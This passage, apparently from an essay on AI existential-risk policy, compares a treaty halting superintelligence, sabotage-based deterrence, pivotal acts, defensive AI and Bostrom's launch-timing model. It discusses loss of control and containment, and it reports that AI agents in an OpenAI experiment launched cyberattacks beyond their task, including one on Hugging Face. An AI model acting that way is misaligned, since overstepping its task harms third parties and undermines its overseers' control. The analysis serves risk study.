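Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's governance team, propose to stop the race altogether. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would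 have to keep it in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the governing council, and each would have a veto.

The treaty has no expiry date, and the council reviews it every three years. A country may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the other countries may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence.

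Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest several conditions for ending it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set themselves.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and keep dangerous systems from spreading.
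- A single, globally monitored project does the development with due caution.

They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might be too short. Alignment may turn out to be very hard, and governments would also need time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

This treaty clearly provides a respite if countries obey it. Whether it can hold the yearly risk at a fixed level depends on its most controversial part, a ban on research into better AI algorithms. A cluster of 16 H100 chips running at full capacity needs about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a forbidden training run on unmonitored hardware is barely practical. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five more years at that rate, the same cluster could match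 the two-year run in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. If research continued, the danger would grow even if everyone stayed within the limits on chips.

One precedent gives some reason to worry about how long the treaty would last. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew in 2019. If such treaties had a constant yearly chance of ending and lasted 32 years on average, about one in five would last at least 50 years. One case is very weak evidence, and the draft treaty would be much harder to leave. But if it collapsed before anyone met the conditions for ending it, it would work like A, or perhaps worse, because a country could resume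 quickly with the existing chips.

Governments would have to add controls on engineered pathogens and other dangers that don't depend on training a superintelligence to hold total existential risk at a fixed low level. To keep the total risk over all time small, they would also need to exit the treaty in a way that leaves humanity safer than it was under the treaty. The suggested conditions are easier to check than a probability because they describe good research and careful development, but they don't limit the risk that remains afterwards.

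Waiting for a better exit is also risky. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If secret projects carried an existential risk of 0.5% a year, waiting twenty more years would lower the chance of survival by almost ten percentage points. To justify the wait, safety research would have to lower the risk of the eventual launch by more than that.

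### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to restrain one another without a long negotiation. A state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. It will therefore spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, openly attack its computers and, if all else fails, bomb its data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

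They say the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades", so they are explicitly seeking a respite. They hope AI will meanwhile make countries richer and relations friendlier. States could then let AI systems carry out AI research slowly, under international supervision, until it leads to superintelligence, and the states could share the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues would like the tolerance for risk to stay near Compton's three in a million. They also think that starting fully automated AI research at full speed today would very probably lead to a loss of control. Reducing the risk of disaster from even odds to three in a million means making the process about 170,000 times safer. That would still take research, which growth and better diplomatic relations might give researchers the time to do.

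*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but finds it implausible that sabotage could stop AI progress permanently rather than slow it. Deterrence also risks military escalation. If developers could protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think such protection is impractical. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray it.

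The standoff's safety depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. If it has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and one breakdown in ten leads to an existential catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.1%, the same as under B. If breakdowns are five times as likely, the yearly risk is 0.5%, and humanity's chance of surviving 50 years is 78%, slightly lower than under C.

To hold the risk at a fixed low level, states would have to rely less on threats and more on inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complies, which would protect its secrets. With enough inspection, their arrangement would resemble MIRI's draft treaty. They dismiss voluntary moratoria as toothless, but the draft treaty provides for verification and allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

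### A pivotal act by a limited AI

A developer might follow MIRI's 2017 strategy and use a limited AI to prevent others from building dangerous AI for a long time. If this succeeds, humanity gets a respite. The yearly risk stays low only if somebody maintains the protection as technology changes, so the developer would have to do this permanently or hand the job to someone else. For the total risk to be small, people would also have to use the respite to reach lasting safety, as they would under A.

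One objection to acting alone is that it creates new dangers before it removes old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what might happen if the United States began a national project to win a monopoly on superintelligence. Satellites would find the site, rivals would respond without waiting to learn the winner's plans, and the typical result would be "extreme escalation". A well-meant project to prevent catastrophe would alarm rivals for the same reasons, since they can't inspect anyone's intentions. Secrecy might protect the project from attack, but it would also keep outsiders from finding its mistakes. The developer also has a reason to hurry, because it has to finish before anybody else builds something dangerous.

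The danger grows if several groups each decide to act. Suppose each attempt carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. A single attempt that produces A's respite leaves humanity with an 81% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 36% if nobody acts. If four groups fail before a fifth succeeds, the chance falls to 53%, even though each group might be right that its own attempt was better than doing nothing.

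Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country may use force only where there is credible evidence of a forbidden project, normally after sanctions and other peaceful measures. It has to publish its purpose and say when it will stop, and the council reviews what it did. Acting together under these rules would give up the speed and surprise that a unilateral act depends on, but other countries would have less reason to see the action as the start of a conquest.

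### AI tools for defence and coordination

AI could also help people protect themselves without stopping anybody. It could find software flaws before attackers do, or help officials verify agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI forecasts could show leaders how much a measure would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

If such tools permanently cut a 2% yearly risk to 0.2%, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 50 years and about a 14% chance of surviving a thousand. This is better than A because their protection does not lapse and the tools themselves do not require great power over anyone.

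Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with engineered diseases, may remain much cheaper than any protection against them. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers may have the better tools for the first few years. A superintelligence could also bring new kinds of weapon. Scher and colleagues find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. That seems overconfident about technologies nobody has invented yet, but even one such technology would matter. If it added 0.1% to the annual risk, humanity would have only B's 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, even with perfect protection against everything else.

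Governments would need to restrict the few technologies that defenders can't handle in order to bring risk down to a fixed low level. Keeping the total risk small would require defences to continue improving faster than new technology adds to the danger.

### An aligned superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects an aligned superintelligence to reduce other dangers, such as wars and new biological weapons. Launching one is the proposal most likely to satisfy the strictest criterion, but it fails the weakest criterion at first because the year of the launch may be the most dangerous in history.

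In the example with a 2% yearly risk, launching immediately gives humanity a better chance of lasting for ever than C does, provided the launch risk is below 25% and a successful launch brings complete safety. A 10% launch risk would leave a 90% chance of lasting for ever, but that one decision would use up the entire risk budget in Ord's example. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters.

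The system also has to stay aligned after a successful launch. If the chance of its goals drifting beyond repair stayed constant over time, catastrophe would eventually follow, as it would with institutions that had a constant chance of permanent collapse. Somebody also has to decide whose instructions the system follows. Scher and colleagues fear that between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence and use it to rule permanently. Any single authority strong enough to keep the peace poses the same danger. Developers would therefore have to add working checks on the system's owners and a way to detect and correct drift in its goals.

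### Why a weaker criterion needs less from AI

A respite may require no new AI, because inspectors can count chips and satellites can find data centres. AI that checks whether factories and laboratories are obeying the rules would help, but it would not need to be able to design weapons or persuade governments. Holding total risk low for centuries is a much broader job, because it involves dealing with pathogens, wars and inventions that do not exist yet. Keeping the risk falling means staying ahead of all these threats. If people delegate that job to AI, they will need something close to superintelligence.

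Every extra capability makes a system harder to align, so someone who accepts a respite as the end of the acute risk period can rely on weaker and safer systems. But if the long-run plan still involves a superintelligence, this weaker criterion only postpones the problem of aligning it.

Suppose a powerful AI that would bring lasting safety has a 30% risk of catastrophe if people build it now. A limited AI has a 5% risk and gains A's 50 years at 0.2% a year. If people use the limited system first and the powerful one afterwards, their chance of lasting for ever is

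0.95 × 0.905 × (1 − p)

where p is the powerful system's risk after 50 years of research. This beats the immediate 70% if p is below about 19%. If research achieves nothing and p is still 30%, the detour lowers the chance to 60%.

Some AI companies hope to automate alignment research with limited systems, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that building stronger ones means accepting more of the danger the research is supposed to remove. The early systems would also have to be trustworthy, or people would need a way to get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. They allow that the plan might succeed with enough caution, but call it an irresponsible gamble at these stakes.

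### What delay costs people now alive

None of the calculations so far include the people who die while a strict criterion keeps humanity waiting for safer technology. Disease and old age kill about 170,000 people every day. In his paper, Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

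He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. For a simple choice between launching now and never, a launch with a risk x raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

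Most people who want to wait do not want to wait for ever, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400, p₀ the launch risk today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is no greater than 1. The table applies this formula to several cases. The last row gives the risk that remains when a wait of the best length ends.

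| Launch risk today | Risk falls 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk after the best wait | 32% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when the danger is high and research is fairly slow, because fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it hardly worthwhile. When waiting is worthwhile, the risk at launch depends only on the speed of research and the death rates, not on how dangerous the technology was at the start.

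These levels are far above what a strict criterion would allow. Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to wait eight months and accept a 19% risk. Someone who insisted on 1% would have to wait 28 years. In his model, about half of the people alive today would have died by then, and the average life expectancy of today's population would be about 700 years instead of 1,120.

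Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best wait in this example grows from eight months to about two and a half years. If life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, earlier launches look more attractive. People who dislike gambling with the years they already have should wait somewhat longer. The best date is also earlier for the old and the sick, who may not live to see a later launch, than for the young and healthy.

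In Bostrom's most detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system they can study. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, still fast for about another year, and then slows. It is often best to reach a finished system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

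### Replies to the case against delay

The most direct reply is that future people count too. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and mentions his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future people are counted. In the example, waiting 28 years lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 1%. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the value of humanity's future will think that reduction is worth an enormous sacrifice.

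Counting future people favours waiting only if humanity is reasonably safe in the meantime. If a successful launch would also end every other existential risk, waiting longer for a safer launch improves humanity's chance of survival only if existential risk during those years is below about 0.7% a year. At 2% a year, waiting would reduce that chance. A strict standard for launching superintelligence therefore needs an effective respite first, whether from a treaty or something else.

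Some medical benefits need not wait for superintelligence. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose makes exceptions for safe AI with specific uses, which could include medical research. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify much longer delays. By his formula, if research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, halving the present death rate would lower the acceptable risk from 19% to 10%. Developing such treatments first would greatly reduce what people now alive lose under a strict criterion.

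The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may reasonably accept a 19% risk of dying for a chance of a much longer life. It doesn't follow that a company or a government may accept the same risk for everybody, including people who would refuse it.

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. It could drive the work into secret military projects. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Enforcing the pause might require a government powerful enough to become a tyranny, and a pause meant to be short might turn into a permanent ban because the people in charge always preferred to wait a little longer. A stricter criterion makes this last danger greater. If nobody can show that the conditions for a launch have been met, the pause never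 ends, and humanity may permanently give up much of what it was trying to protect.

His advice to move quickly and pause late has its own weakness, because it assumes that developers can control a finished but undeployed system while they study it. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, since it could do harm as soon as somebody runs it. The Indian Express reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI experiment carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were far from superintelligent. If developers cannot reliably contain a much stronger system, it could do harm before the pause begins.
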